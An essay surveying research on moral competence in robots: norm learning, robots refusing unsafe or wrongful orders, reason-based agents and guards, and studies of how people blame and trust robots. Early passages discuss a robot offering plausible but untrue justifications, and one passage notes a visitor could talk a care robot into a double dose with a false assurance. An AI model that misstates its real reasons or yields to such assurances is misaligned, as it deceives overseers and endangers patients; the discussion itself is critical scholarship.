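Malle and Scheutz think the most important social function of morality is to regulate people's behaviour, which requires people to talk to one another. A morally competent robot would explain its conduct in the way people expect. If it broke a norm on purpose, it would give the reasons that justified doing so. If it broke one by accident, it would say what caused the accident and what it could have done to prevent it. The robot could also use this ability before it acts, by imagining the objections people might raise. Malle says that if it can find an explanation they would accept, the action has passed "a social criterion for moral behavior".

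A robot could give an acceptable explanation that isn't true. Schmiljun (2017) points out in *Robot Morality* that a robot might hide its real reasons if some higher norm seemed to require it. Malle wants the robot to keep a reliable record of its reasoning and to translate it into terms people understand. That would help, provided the explanation came from the record and not from a separate system that had learned what people like to hear.

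The robot would also criticise others, which Malle expects to raise more social difficulties than technical ones. People will probably see robots as low in status, and they don't welcome criticism from those they see that way, so a robot should sometimes keep quiet unless safety is at stake. But it would have some advantages. It could warn a police officer about a looming violation without showing anger or being overheard. It could also refuse an immoral order, because it wouldn't share the human need to please, and its refusal might encourage the people around it to refuse too.

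### When people will treat robots as moral agents

Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat robots as moral agents, with some rights and obligations and open to blame, if people perceive the robots to have a system of norms and some of the other parts of moral competence. In the abstract on the laboratory's website, they require a moral vocabulary and at least one of the remaining three parts, whereas in the published paper they require any one of the other four. Experiments can test this prediction because it is about how people will behave, but it leaves open whether people would be right to treat robots this way.

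Both thresholds are low. A satnav that tells the driver aloud to obey the speed limit stores a norm, has a few words for it, detects the violation and communicates it, yet nobody treats it as a moral agent. Malle and Scheutz could answer that a list of speed limits isn't a system of norms, since nothing in the device connects the limits to anything more general, such as not endangering people. That is fair, but the prediction then depends heavily on how rich the system of norms has to seem. They also mention a study in which toddlers at a child care centre came to treat a robot as a peer after a few months. This suggests that familiarity matters as well as ability, although treating something as a playmate is very different from holding it to account.

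Suppose the care robot's patient refuses the pill. The time, the place and the robot's role would activate a small set of norms, such as keeping to the prescription, respecting an adult's refusal and preventing harm, each with a strength learned from patients, relatives and nurses. The robot would then try to judge the refusal. If the patient meant to refuse, it would look for the reason, most simply by asking, and might learn about the nausea. If the patient was confused, it would look for ways to prevent a missed dose. If the pill were a mild painkiller, the norm of respecting the refusal would probably outweigh the others. If it were a heart drug, calling the nurse would probably be the lesser violation, and the robot would tell the patient why it was calling. If the robot accepted the refusal and the patient ended up in hospital, it would explain its decision to the daughter. If she said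 it should have asked about side effects, it would ask the next time.

### Is competence a sum of parts?

Schmiljun objects to each of the five parts, sometimes hastily. For example, he asks why a robot should learn human moral words when binary code is more precise, but a robot needs those words to talk with people. He also argues that if a robot had all five parts, people would have to accept it as a person. Malle does think it may become unethical to deny very competent robots all moral standing, though their rights might be limited and depend on their role. But the five parts are abilities to judge and act, which make a robot more like a moral agent. Showing that a robot can be wronged takes a further argument.

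In *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, Schmiljun (2019) raises the more serious objection that Malle and Scheutz treat competence as a set of separate objects that engineers can add or leave out. He prefers Georg Lind's theory, in which moral behaviour has two aspects. Orientation is the kind of principle a person prefers, and competence is the ability to apply it consistently while taking account of differences between situations. These aspects can't be separated, just as a moving car can't have speed without direction.

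Malle and Scheutz don't claim that the parts are independent. They say that judgment, action and communication all require norms, and Malle says that he had no space to examine how the underlying capacities depend on one another. But Schmiljun is right that some combinations would be bad. A robot that judged well but said little would be useful, whereas one that gave fluent reasons for its decisions but made them on some other basis would be worse than one that couldn't explain itself, because people would trust it too much. Engineers can therefore build the parts one at a time, but a robot with only some of them may not be safe to sell.

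Lind's theory doesn't replace the list. Schmiljun concedes that it was made for human beings and leaves open how to turn moral orientations into algorithms. An engineer who accepted the theory would still have to build parts that store norms, detect violations and give explanations.

### Whose norms?

Schmiljun also asks which norms a robot should have, and whether its makers should decide country by country. He repeats the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's warning that systems which learn virtues from experience can pick up prejudices, for example about skin colour. Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm makes this worry more serious, because any instruction counts as a norm if enough people follow it and demand it of one another, whether or not it is a good one. Under this definition, the psychopaths who treated the rule against hitting a child as etiquette had understood the norm correctly.

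Malle himself gives a difficult case. Soldiers are often reluctant to report violations by others in their unit, even of human rights. If enough of them keep quiet and expect their comrades to do the same, silence is a norm of the unit. Malle nevertheless wants a robot in the unit to report violations, after it has earned some trust and announced that it has a duty to do so. That seems right, but the robot can't have learned this duty from the unit. It has to take its norms from a wider community that demands such reports, such as the army as a whole or the public.

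This works only as long as the wider community is better than the narrower one. A robot that had learned its norms in a slave-owning society would have returned runaways to their owners, and could have justified this in terms most of the owners' neighbours accepted. Malle might reply that such a society also had abstract norms, such as respect for other people, which its own critics used to argue against slavery. But when norms conflict, the robot is supposed to follow the one that people demand more strongly, which in that society was the return of runaways. The robot would therefore have sided with the majority when the critics were right.

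In Lind's scheme, which he takes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, the most advanced moral orientations are "post-conventional", meaning that they are based on universal principles of justice rather than a society's rules. Schmiljun wonders whether engineers should give robots only these and the conventional orientations, and leave out those that concern only reward and injury to oneself. Engineers would then need to decide which principles are universal, which is close to choosing an ethical theory, something Malle hoped to avoid. A more modest remedy would be to fix a few norms that local demands can never outweigh, such as a ban on restraining a competent patient to make them swallow a pill. Someone would still have to draw up the list and defend it to people whose customs it overruled.

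## Robots that learn norms, refuse orders and justify themselves

Malle and Scheutz wanted engineers to build the abilities on their list, and in 2014 the US Office of Naval Research paid for an attempt. Scheutz led the project at Tufts University, with Malle at Brown University and Selmer Bringsjord at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In an interview Brown published when the grant began, Malle said his laboratory would study how people learn norms, talk about them and blame one another, and computer scientists would turn the findings into software. Members of the public would then test the robots, so that Malle could learn whether they found a robot's explanations convincing and would leave a loved one in its care.

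Malle thought a moral robot would need many processes connecting perception, learning, decisions and conversation, rather than a single algorithm, so morality couldn't be added after the rest was built. Scheutz gave an engineer's argument for the same conclusion.

### Why a list of forbidden actions is not enough

Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* begins with hypothetical but plausible cases in which robots with ordinary safety features still cause harm. A robot vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat sitting on it, and the cat sprains an ankle jumping off. A warehouse robot stops suddenly to avoid a worker, who runs into it because it stopped. The designers' precautions cover only the situations they thought of, and the robots can't learn from the harm because they don't detect it.

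An obvious repair is to give the robot a list of forbidden actions to check before it does anything. Scheutz follows this idea through a series of fixes:

1. The robot drops any action that is on the list. It may then do nothing, which can also be wrong.
2. The programmers add doing nothing to the list and tell the robot to take the best action that remains.
3. In some situation every action turns out to be on the list, and the robot has no answer.
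4. The programmers let it fall back on the action with the highest utility, which is its ordinary score for costs and benefits. But nobody designed that score to compare wrongs. A robot that counts the energy it uses might call for help and wait when it should carry a badly wounded person to hospital.

The programmers could add moral penalties to the score, but they would have to decide how much energy a person's life is worth, and the robot often couldn't get the numbers it needed in time. Scheutz concludes that robots must represent norms explicitly and reason about them when choosing what to do.

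This is a good argument against a bare list. It is less clear that moral reasoning has to run throughout a robot's software, because a separate component could do the reasoning and pass on its conclusions, as in some recent designs.

### Learning what is allowed where

A robot that reasons about norms needs a source for them. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, collected norms from people online. They showed 100 people photographs of everyday scenes and gave them a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, forbidden or supposed to do there. Of those asked what is allowed in a library, 84% mentioned reading.

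Another 360 people looked at the same photographs and judged 14 actions for each. Seven were the most common answers for that scene, and seven came from other scenes. For the library, people accepted the common answers 99% of the time, but the actions from other scenes, such as eating and running, only 43% of the time.

Since people don't agree perfectly, the robot also has to record how well supported each norm is. The researchers gave every norm a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence. The lower number is the support for the norm, and the upper number is 1 minus the support against it. The gap between them measures the remaining uncertainty, so a robot with no evidence starts at [0, 1].

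Take the norm that talking is permitted in a library. Each new answer moves both numbers according to the formula

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × answer

where the weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.9 and 0.1. If the first person says that talking is permitted, the answer counts as 1 for both numbers, and [0, 1] becomes [0.1, 1]. If the next person says that it isn't, the answer counts as 0, and the interval becomes [0.09, 0.9]. The robot now has 0.09 in favour, 0.1 against, and the rest undecided.

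*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, describes a simulated agent that went through the survey answers in this way. Only 42% of people had said talking was permitted in the library, and the agent finished with [0.27, 0.64], which means 0.27 support in favour and 0.36 (1 minus 0.64) against. About 43% of that support was in favour, very close to the human figure. Everyone had said talking was permitted in a boardroom, and there the agent reached [0.62, 1].

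The researchers also simulated an agent that was unsure which room it was in when it came near the boardroom door. It counted some of the boardroom talking as evidence about the library, and finished with an interval of [0.57, 0.78] for talking in the library. Its estimate was further from people's actual opinion than the first agent's, and the narrower interval means it was also more confident. Learning norms for each context works only if the robot can tell the contexts apart.

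The researchers chose the scenes and the actions, set how reliably each agent recognised its surroundings, and used the survey answers in place of observations of people.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried the same kind of representation on a real humanoid robot called Pepper. They drove it to ten places at Pennsylvania State University, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper looked around, guessed what kind of room it was in, and asked up to three questions about which of its six actions were allowed there. It correctly identified the kind of room in four of the five cases where it had seen that kind before, and correctly treated four of the other five rooms as new kinds. The experimenter typed in the name of each room and the answers to the questions.

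In the first library, the experimenter told Pepper that it must not talk quietly, and Pepper recorded [0, 0] for permission. In the second library, Pepper was told that it could, and the interval became [0, 0.5]. A single answer therefore left no uncertainty in the interval, and after one answer each way the interval still favoured the first. Pepper never had to act on what it had learned, as Ayub and Wagner left that step for later.

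*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that learned norms and acted on them, though only norms about property. It learned from examples what it was allowed to do with people's belongings, and it treated an apparent breach of a rule as evidence about who owned an object. It then followed the norms while handling objects in simulation and in the real world.

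### Refusing an order

A robot with norms will sometimes have to disobey the people it works for. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list what a robot should establish before it accepts an order:

- Knowledge: does it know how to do this?
- Capacity: is it physically able to?
- Priority and timing: can it do this now?
- Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
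- Permissibility: would doing this violate a norm?

Robots could already refuse because they didn't know how to do something or weren't able to. Briggs and Scheutz concentrated on role and permissibility, which they combined in one rule:

obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone ⇒ adopt X as a goal

A supervisor can oblige the robot to do most things, but some orders must come from an administrator. The robot is allowed not to perform an unsafe action, meaning one that might harm anyone, including the robot itself.

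They demonstrated this with a Nao, the same small humanoid that the Andersons used, standing on a table. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. The person then told it to walk forward, toward the edge. The robot knew how to walk, its role obliged it to obey, and it had no belief that walking was dangerous, so it accepted the goal. But its walking routine began by checking the sonar, which detected nothing to stand on. The routine failed, and the robot said it couldn't walk forward because there was no support ahead.

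When the person repeated the order, the robot refused for a different reason. It now believed there was no support ahead and inferred that moving forward a metre might harm it. This time it didn't try to walk, and objected that walking was unsafe. The person promised to catch it. The robot's rule about edges allowed for exceptions, so it accepted the promise and walked when the person next gave the order.

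Briggs and Scheutz wrote the rule about edges by hand, along with the code that chose which reason to give. Safety was the robot's only norm. They also filmed it refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing to obey someone who lacked the right role, but they left systematic tests for later.

The robot accepted the promise without checking that the person was able to catch it. That matters little when only the robot can be damaged. But if a care robot accepted assurances in the same way, a visitor could obtain a double dose for a patient by telling the robot that the doctor had approved it.

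### What a refusal tells people

The order of the checks also matters. Briggs and Scheutz's robot checks whether it knows how to do something before it checks whether doing so is permissible. If someone told it to steal a wallet, it might reply that it didn't know how, which would suggest that it was otherwise willing.

*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) tested which reasons people want to hear when a robot has several for refusing an order. The researchers showed 97 Americans videos in which someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty, or held water or hot coffee. The robot always refused, and participants chose whether it would give no reason, say that the act would be wrong, say that the act would probably fail, or give both reasons.

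Of the 291 choices, 258 were for a refusal on the grounds that the act was wrong. About half of these were for refusals based on that reason alone, and the rest were for refusals that also cited the robot's probable failure. Only 13 choices were for a refusal based solely on the robot's inability. The preference changed little with how wrong or difficult the act was.

The experiment was limited because the researchers had already told participants what the robot could do, so participants had little need to hear it again. Participants also thought every request was wrong, even the one with the empty cup, so the result may not hold for trivial breaches of manners. Still, it counts against a robot that stops looking for reasons as soon as it finds a practical excuse.

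A robot can also seem willing to do wrong just by asking a question. When an order is ambiguous, robots often ask what the person means before considering whether they should obey. Jackson and Williams found that when the request is wrongful, such a question can weaken people's own norms. Suppose someone wants a colleague's backpack to break into the laptop inside, and the robot asks which backpack to fetch. By asking, the robot implies that fetching it would be fine, and anyone who hears the exchange may start to find the act more acceptable. Robots therefore need to check the possible meanings of an order against their norms before they ask for clarification. Hanson and colleagues point out that this affects the design of the whole system, because the moral information has to be ready earlier in the conversation.

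### Citing the norm that won

A robot that refuses an order names the norm the order would break, but if it has broken a norm itself, it has to name another that mattered more. Scheutz reports that in earlier experiments people accepted a robot disobeying orders for the good of its team, provided it justified doing so. Hanson and colleagues note that 2019 work by Kasenberg and others put a robot's violations into ordinary language but didn't explain how to choose between several explanations. Around the same time, Malle and Scheutz judged that robots had "at best rudimentary moral competence".

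If a robot ranks its norms, the ranking can determine both what it does and which norm it cites to justify it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its example is an agent that must carry a package across a narrow bridge over a river. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and if the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it knocks them in. Anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out.

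Engineers could simply reward the agent for rescues and penalise it for pushing people. But the sizes of the rewards would then decide what it did when the two duties conflicted, and it would have no reason to give except that one total was higher. Baum and colleagues use rules that lead from a fact to a duty:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

They take their logic from the philosopher John Horty, who treats such rules as defaults, which hold unless a higher-ranked rule defeats them. Before each move, the agent goes through these steps:

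1. It takes in the morally relevant facts and finds the rules that apply to them.
2. It checks whether any next move would fit all the resulting duties. If a person on the bridge is blocking the way to someone who is drowning, no move does.
3. If duties conflict, it drops the lower-ranked one. If neither ranks higher, it picks one at random.
4. It rules out every move that doesn't fit the remaining duties, and chooses from the rest the move that best serves its delivery.

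The agent always settles on duties that at least one move can satisfy, so it never ends up with every action forbidden. Scheutz's list of forbidden actions failed in that situation.

The same steps provide the justification. If rescuing ranks above waiting, the agent can cite the drowning person as its reason for stepping onto an occupied bridge, and the ranking explains why it didn't wait even though someone was on the bridge. If it chose at random, it can only say that it had a reason for what it did and no stronger reason against it.

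### How the agent takes correction

The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge". When the agent does something wrong, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. The agent adds this as a rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule it was following at the time. Suppose the agent has one rule that calls for rescuing and another that calls for waiting, but hasn't ranked them, and it waits while someone drowns. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. From then on, it puts rescuing first whenever the two rules conflict.

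The Andersons' program, GenEth, also learned from experts who explained their verdicts, but only before the robot was in use. Baum and colleagues' agent can go on learning afterwards, from anyone in the role of judge. GenEth made the ethicist resolve contradictory verdicts, but Baum and colleagues' agent accepts them. If one judge tells it to put rescuing first and another tells it to put waiting first, it ranks each rule above the other. Baum and colleagues left the problem of inconsistent feedback for future work.

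Dargasz (2025) built the first working version, called a reason-based artificial moral agent (RBAMA), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University. The RBAMA distinguishes duties that limit what it may do from duties that require it to act. When its only duty is to avoid pushing people, it continues its delivery, choosing among the safe moves. When it has to rescue someone, it suspends the delivery, and a neural network trained for rescues takes over.

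In Dargasz's first tests, the agent learned its reasons from corrections and acted on them. The tests ran in a simulation that supplied the agent with the morally relevant facts, and the judge that corrected it was a program with rules Dargasz had written. The agent therefore recovered the moral view already contained in those rules. This is a reasonable way to test the learning mechanism, but it doesn't show how the mechanism would cope with human critics.

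Another problem is that a fixed ranking of the two rules ignores probabilities. Dargasz suggests that an agent that puts rescuing first, and pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would want to know how likely the rescue was to succeed and whether the person on the bridge would survive the fall, and Dargasz acknowledges that such probabilities affect people's intuitions. A judge could teach the agent narrower rules for different odds, but the agent would need a great many and would have to make the relevant mistakes first.

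A care robot of this kind might start with a rule to respect refusals and no rule about drugs that are dangerous to miss. If a patient refused a heart pill, it would let the matter drop. Afterwards a nurse would tell it that it should have called, because missing a heart drug is dangerous. The robot would add that rule and rank it above respecting refusals. The next time, it would call the nurse and could tell the patient why. It would still respect a refusal of a mild painkiller, since the new rule wouldn't apply. But it would overlook nausea until somebody gave it a way to detect it. If a relative told it to hide the pill in the patient's food, it should refuse and say that this would be wrong, even if it also didn't know how to prepare food.

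### Reasoning from outside the agent

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to almost any AI agent, including language models. GRACE leaves the original agent to pursue its task and adds two components. A moral module determines which kinds of action are permissible, and a guard blocks any other action the agent proposes. A moral advisor, who could be a user or a committee of experts, corrects the system much as the judge did.

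Their example is an AI therapist whose rules require it to protect private information. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Because the patient's location is private, the therapist does nothing. The advisor objects that the therapist should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable, and the moral module adds this reason and ranks it above privacy. If the therapist later decides to report a danger by phone, the guard checks that it is calling an emergency number.

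Scheutz wanted moral reasoning deep inside the robot, whereas GRACE keeps it in a separate module. Jahn and colleagues argue that this separation makes the reasoning easier to inspect and correct. When something goes wrong, the moral module can determine whether it permitted the wrong kind of action or the agent did something impermissible that the guard failed to stop. The cause would be much harder to find in a single neural network.

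But the separation doesn't hold in the hardest version of the example, where the patient announces the same plan and asks the therapist not to intervene. The system has one rule to follow the patient's wishes and another to report foreseeable harm, and neither outranks the other. The moral module permits following either rule, so the original agent decides, perhaps by estimating how serious the danger is. Whether to override the patient's wishes is the main moral question in the case, and GRACE leaves it to the agent it was supposed to constrain. The advisor could rank the two rules afterwards, but that would be too late for this patient.

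The therapist example has been worked out only on paper. Small trial versions of GRACE exist for reinforcement learning and for language models, and the group is building a full one. The group has yet to test how much the moral checks slow an agent down, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and whether the system can learn from real human overseers.

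## Experiments on how people blame and trust robots

Coeckelbergh wants people to hold a robot responsible to the degree that it appears to be a moral agent. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent once it seems to have norms and some ability to use them. Both positions depend on how people react when a robot does something wrong. Psychologists have tested these reactions for more than a decade, mostly by asking people to judge robots in short stories.

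### A robot that withheld a prize

In an early experiment, *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues gave 40 undergraduates 15 minutes each in person with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Each student went on a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize, but Robovie got the score wrong and denied the prize to students who had earned it. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

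The researchers interviewed each student for 50 minutes afterwards, and 26 of them (65%) held Robovie at least partly to blame. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that the students held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a machine, which Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* identifies as a vending machine.

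The comparison with a vending machine matters because people shout at vending machines that keep their money, so a few angry words to Robovie would prove little. The students distinguished between the two, but the experiment doesn't show why, because Robovie differed from a vending machine in several ways at once. It looked roughly human, talked, and had just spent a quarter of an hour with them.

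### The runaway train

Researchers can't let a robot kill someone in an experiment, so Malle and his colleagues study life-and-death decisions using a story set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall, killing all four. In one version of the story, a human repairman must decide whether to switch the train to a side rail, where it would kill a single miner instead. In another, an advanced repair robot must decide. Participants learn what the agent decided, say whether the decision was morally wrong, and move a slider to show how much blame the agent deserves.

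The review *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* summarises the first results. People blamed the human considerably more for sacrificing the one miner than for doing nothing, but did not make this distinction for the robot. Far fewer people thought the sacrifice was wrong when a robot made it.

In 2016 Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, investigated what kind of robot people had been imagining. They added drawings of the agent, which was a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. The story described both robots in exactly the same words. They ran three experiments online, with 633, 941 and 423 people. The third changed the story slightly, so that the agent had to drop a heavy cart onto the track to stop the train. The average blame in the first and third experiments was as follows:

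| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with pictures | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, with pictures | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, text only | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with a picture | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

(The figures for the first experiment are for a neutral wording of the story.)

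The pattern did not appear in the second and largest experiment. People blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot. Malle and Scheutz call this a failure to replicate, but they still conclude from the other two experiments that people judge a mechanical robot differently from a human and judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a human.

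The evidence that people judge humans and mechanical robots differently is modest. If people judged both alike, chance would still produce a difference as large as the one found with pictures in the third experiment about 8% of the time. Malle and Scheutz report 3% for the text-only version, but they appear to have used a more lenient, one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 6%. The evidence that the robot's appearance matters is weaker. In the first experiment, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between the two robots about 11% of the time.

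In half of the first experiment, the story emphasised the victim by describing the agent as directing the train toward the single miner, instead of switching it onto the side rail. With that wording, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared.

### People who refused to judge

When Malle and Scheutz asked all participants to explain their ratings, many explicitly rejected artificial agents as targets of blame. The share was 35.5% in the first experiment, 32.5% in the second and 23% in the third. In their previous studies, between a quarter and a third of participants had either denied that the robot had moral capacities or held its programmers responsible.

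Fewer people, between 12% and 17%, refused to say whether the machine's decision was morally wrong, which is a judgment of the act rather than the agent. In the third experiment, which included pictures, 45% of those who judged the stationary AI system refused to blame it, compared with 26% of those who judged the robots. Although the robot's body only stands at a railway switch in the story, having a body seems to make blame feel more appropriate.

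The refusals also affect the averages. Many of those who refused set the slider to zero, so a low average can mean that people found the robot's decision excusable or that some thought no robot could be blamed. In part of the first experiment, people seemed to blame the mechanical robot less than the human overall, with average ratings of 27.8 and 38.7, but this difference disappeared when Malle and Scheutz excluded the people who had refused.

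### Other dilemmas, countries and robots

Later studies consistently found that many people will blame a machine, but their results differ on whether people blame it more or less than a human. According to the review of moral dilemmas, Komatsu and colleagues found that Japanese students judged humans and robots the same way, whether the agent acted or not. In 2021, however, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed robots more than humans for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which reports research in the United States, Japan and Germany, describes the evidence as mixed and strongly dependent on context. For example, Shank and DeSanti found that people judged AI systems that had broken moral norms in real cases much less harshly than humans who had done the same.

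Research on car crashes is just as divided. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In another, people judged a crash more harshly and thought the victims deserved more compensation if automation had caused it.

In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Meier, Wylie and Laham tested cases in which a person and a machine both acted autonomously. In three studies of driving, medical and military decisions, the 628 participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. This gives some support to Véliz's worry that blaming machines lets people off, although the people in these cases acted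 alongside the machine and had not designed it.

People's judgments about what an agent should do are easier to predict than whom they will blame. In *AI in the Sky*, participants considered a missile strike on terrorists that would endanger a child. More than 80% said the agent should launch the missile, whether it was a human pilot or one of two artificial agents. Yet they blamed the human pilot much more for cancelling than for launching, and blamed the artificial agents about equally for either. The researchers think this is because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure. A pilot who launches can presumably appeal to the chain of command, while one who cancels seems to defy it. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a summary of the research, Malle and Scheutz (2021) also report that many people impose the same norms on humans and machines when asked in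 advance how each should decide.

People don't always want robots to save as many lives as possible, though the train studies might suggest they do. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, about which victims a rescuer should save after an accident. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved the two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* adds that people let a human lifeguard choose either way, so they held the robot to a stricter standard.

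It is also unclear whether looking human makes people judge a robot as they judge a human. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes research by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues at the University of Helsinki, in which people rated the decisions of humanoid robots as less ethical than identical decisions by humans or by ordinary-looking robots. Malle and Scheutz had found that people judged humanoids much as they judged humans. The results could both be true, because Malle and Scheutz compared acting with not acting, while Laakasuo compared overall approval. Still, giving a robot a human face may not make people treat it fairly.

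In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave participants different backstories for robots that had done something wrong. Participants credited a robot with more moral knowledge if they were told it had physical or social emotions. This suggests that Coeckelbergh was right to expect emotion to affect people's judgments, though in this experiment a description was enough, and the robot did not have to learn to perform emotions convincingly.

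### Giving reasons

When two norms conflict, a robot that follows one will annoy people who care more about the other. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on whether what the robot says can reduce their disapproval and restore their trust. The experiments compared explanations, which give the robot's reason for acting, with justifications, which also say which norms and values the action upheld. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular act and still trust its general ability to make decisions.

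Similarly, participants in the train studies blamed the human more for intervening than for standing back, but also rated the human who intervened as more intelligent and trustworthy. Blame and trust are therefore different measures, and people may still be willing to rely on a robot they blame a lot.

In a laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that lapses of integrity did more damage to people's moral trust in a robot, while lapses of competence damaged trust in its performance. The robot then apologised, offered compensation or denied the problem. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two responses after both kinds of failure.

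An explanation also has to be believable coming from a robot. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (2026), Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch studied how people respond when a robot offers them a cookie and two dollars. People tend to suspect a hidden catch in overly generous offers, whoever makes them. In earlier experiments, the robot had explained that it had eaten cookies with friends, which is not very convincing from a robot. More plausible explanations reduced the suspicion.

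These studies measure whether people accept a robot's reasons, not whether the reasons are good or even true.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a machine, even when the circumstances and results are identical. People accept both human and robot nurses disobeying orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. So the home-care robot would probably meet less resistance if it respected a refusal than if it overrode one. These findings don't settle whether calling the nurse against the patient's wishes is right, but if the robot does call, it should say that it did so to prevent serious harm, not merely that the patient had missed a dose. The patient might still blame it for calling, but would be more likely to trust it the next evening.

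People who are willing to blame a robot may still not want to put it in charge. In the nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people dislike machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind.

### A cashier that cannot learn

Malle and Scheutz think that blaming a robot makes sense only if the robot can learn from it. The October 2026 paper *Are you willing to steal from a robot?*, from the University of Turku in Finland, suggests that a robot's ability to learn also affects how well people behave towards it. In a series of studies, participants imagined that a grocery store cashier had charged them too little. The cashier was either a human or a robot, and either fast or slow to improve when customers reported its errors. Participants were more dishonest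 with the slow-learning robot, but the speed of learning made no difference with a human cashier.

Participants were as honest with a slow-learning human as with a fast-learning one, so a sense that it was pointless to correct a cashier that would repeat its mistake doesn't seem to explain how they treated robots. Perhaps people feel that they owe a human colleague or shop assistant honesty regardless of ability, but owe it to a robot only if it can respond.

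The result doesn't establish that people regard a robot that learns as a moral agent. The store, not the cashier, loses the money, so it isn't clear that anyone was being dishonest towards the robot. Participants also reported what they would do in an imagined shop, which may differ from what they would do in a real one. The university's article gives no figures, so the effect may be small.

### From blame to agency

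People who blame a robot seem to mean it more literally than people who call a printer stupid. Kahn's students held Robovie more accountable than a vending machine, and people who hear a robot's justification revise their opinion of it, which nobody does for a printer. But people may still apply looser standards when they blame a robot than when they blame a person. *Who is responsible?* (2025) says that blame can harm both parties, so people normally need evidence to justify it. It also notes that biases can appear when this demand is relaxed, as it is towards outsiders. Someone who blames a robot for a stranger's death in a story has little reason to be careful, because they risk neither a quarrel nor an injustice.

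The question itself may also invite blame. In the train story, the robot "decides", which already describes it as an agent, and participants then rate how much blame it deserves. They could give it none, but to say that the question made no sense, they had to type this in a box. About a quarter to a third did so unprompted, and others may have had the same doubt but moved the slider anyway. People also blame a simple factory machine more when they read that it is an "autonomous robot" than when they read that it is a "machine". The objection is weaker against the Robovie experiment, where some students accused the robot directly.

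Even if most people who blame robots mean it, their blame doesn't show that the robots are moral agents. In these experiments, the amount of blame depended on the label, on how the story described the victim, and perhaps on a drawing, while the robot's abilities stayed the same. If moral agency depends on what a robot can do, blame is an unreliable sign of it.

Coeckelbergh could accept this, because he thinks some ascriptions are more adequate than others, but counting how many people blame a robot won't show which ones are. In Malle and Scheutz's third experiment, participants rated robots' ability to feel fear, pain or pleasure as very low, yet most of them were willing to blame the robot. They were making a mistake on Himma's account, which requires consciousness, but may not have been on Semler's, which doesn't, and the ratings can't show which account is right.

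Malle and Scheutz's prediction doesn't have this difficulty, because it concerns only what people will do. If anything, people are more willing to blame robots than Malle and Scheutz predicted. Participants weren't told that the repair robot had a system of norms, although they may have assumed it did. This doesn't refute Malle and Scheutz, who said only what would be enough for people to treat a robot as a moral agent. But it makes people's willingness to blame a robot a poor test of whether engineers have given it moral competence.

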